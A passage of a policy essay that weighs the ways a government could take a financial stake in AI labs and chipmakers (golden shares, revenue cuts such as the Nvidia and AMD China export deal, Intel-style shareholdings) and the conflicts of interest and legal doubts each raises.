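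A golden share that lets the state veto changes in a company's ownership does not restrict its sales, but one that lets the state veto each new model would give it permanent control over what the lab can sell, without giving up anything in return. To restrain officials, each veto would need an expiry date or a payment for its use. The share also would not let the state require the lab to build a model, only block its sale.

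### A cut of the sales

In July 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume the chip sales to China that it had restricted that April. In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales, which gave the state a reason to permit them. Trump said he had asked for 20%.

A revenue share gives the state a much stronger incentive to allow sales than a small shareholding does. On $1 billion of sales, a 15% revenue share brings the state $150 million whether or not the seller makes a profit. If the seller keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, a 5% shareholder has a claim to $10 million. The state would have to own three-quarters of the company to have a claim to $150 million. All these figures are before tax.

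For each arrangement, the table shows what withholding Anthropic's newest model for six months would cost the state, and what power the arrangement would give the state to withhold it. The last row assumes a revenue share on all of the lab's sales.

| State's interest in the lab | State's share of the $6.5 billion | Power to stop a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares | $0.33 billion | None from the shares |
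| 50% of the shares, with votes | $3.25 billion | Considerable, through the board |
| Golden share | Nothing | Whatever the veto covers |
| 15% of revenue | $0.98 billion | None from the contract |

The chip deal's 15% payment to the US Treasury is hard to justify on security grounds. It would not make the chips less useful to China's armed forces, and if the chips were of no use to them, the government had little reason to restrict sales. Officials could argue that these were older chips and that selling them keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a reasonable case for allowing the exports, but it does not explain the payment. The government had also decided to let sales resume before the companies agreed to pay, so the payment may not have affected that decision.

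The legal basis for the revenue shares is also weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. But Nvidia and AMD wanted the sales and had no interest in suing. In the following months Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for 25% of the sales. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports that a January 2026 licensing rule directed a share of such sales to the government, and estimates that share at roughly 15% to 20%, less than Trump's figure. A state could offer a lab the same terms for foreign access to a restricted model. The lab would probably accept, because it would keep most of the revenue instead of earning none. The state would then earn money only from restrictions it was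 willing to relax, which would give officials a reason to impose more.

### The state as regulator and owner

The government's stake in Intel did not bring it the kind of early information that supporters hope a shareholding in a lab would provide. The company's filing describes the holding as passive, with no board seat or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Officials already get the model itself through the voluntary review, which is far more than a shareholder gets.

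An agency preparing a secret order against a lab would have information that other investors lacked, and the government could hardly trade the lab's shares fairly while it had that information. Trump worried that a stake in Nvidia might expose the government to charges of insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The hope that a state shareholding would bring steadier treatment is better supported. A government that owned part of Anthropic would have looked foolish switching off the company's best product with a few hours' notice. Intel has done well since it gave up shares to the government, but the way it gave them up is less reassuring. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers disclosed in a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer had warned Intel's finance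 chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the board heard that refusing would have consequences. The papers also include advice that directors consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. Steadier treatment gained this way lasts only as long as the company stays on good terms with the administration.

Refusing the state a stake would be riskier for a lab than it would have been for Intel, because the state can restrict the lab's products. There is already a precedent for exchanging shares for permission. The Cato Institute cites a Bloomberg report that the administration asked for and got a stake in Trilogy Metals in return for approving a road the company needed for its Alaskan mine.

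Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compares the government to a referee with money on one of the teams. If the government owned part of a lab, the lab's competitors would have to wonder whether a slow review of their new model was about safety. The president's tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares add to the suspicion, although the White House says outside institutions manage them.

Outside investors might stay away from a company the state controls. In July 2026 Lutnick sought 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, which offered 9.9% instead. Its lawyers warned that the government's terms would "cripple" its ability to raise money or list its shares, and the company walked away. Intel's share price rose after its deal, so investors seem willing to accept a passive holding of a tenth. Labs that must raise tens of billions for computing power could probably still do so if the government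 held the 5% that Altman suggested, but a controlling stake would put their funding at risk.

The administration's authority to acquire these stakes is also doubtful. The administration has often relied on the CHIPS Act of 2022, which funds American chip-making but, as Cato notes, does not expressly authorise taking shares in return. By contrast, Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, when the government also bought shares in private companies. If OpenAI donated a stake, the government would not have to pay for it, but officials would still need a law to distribute the proceeds to households. The Democrats who take over Congress in January have signalled that they will examine the existing holdings.

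The usual remedy for a regulator with a financial interest is to separate regulation from ownership. An independent fund would hold the shares, and the officials who issue export orders would have no contact with it and no stake in its results. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the stake would then do nothing to restrain officials from withholding a model, because they would not bear the loss.
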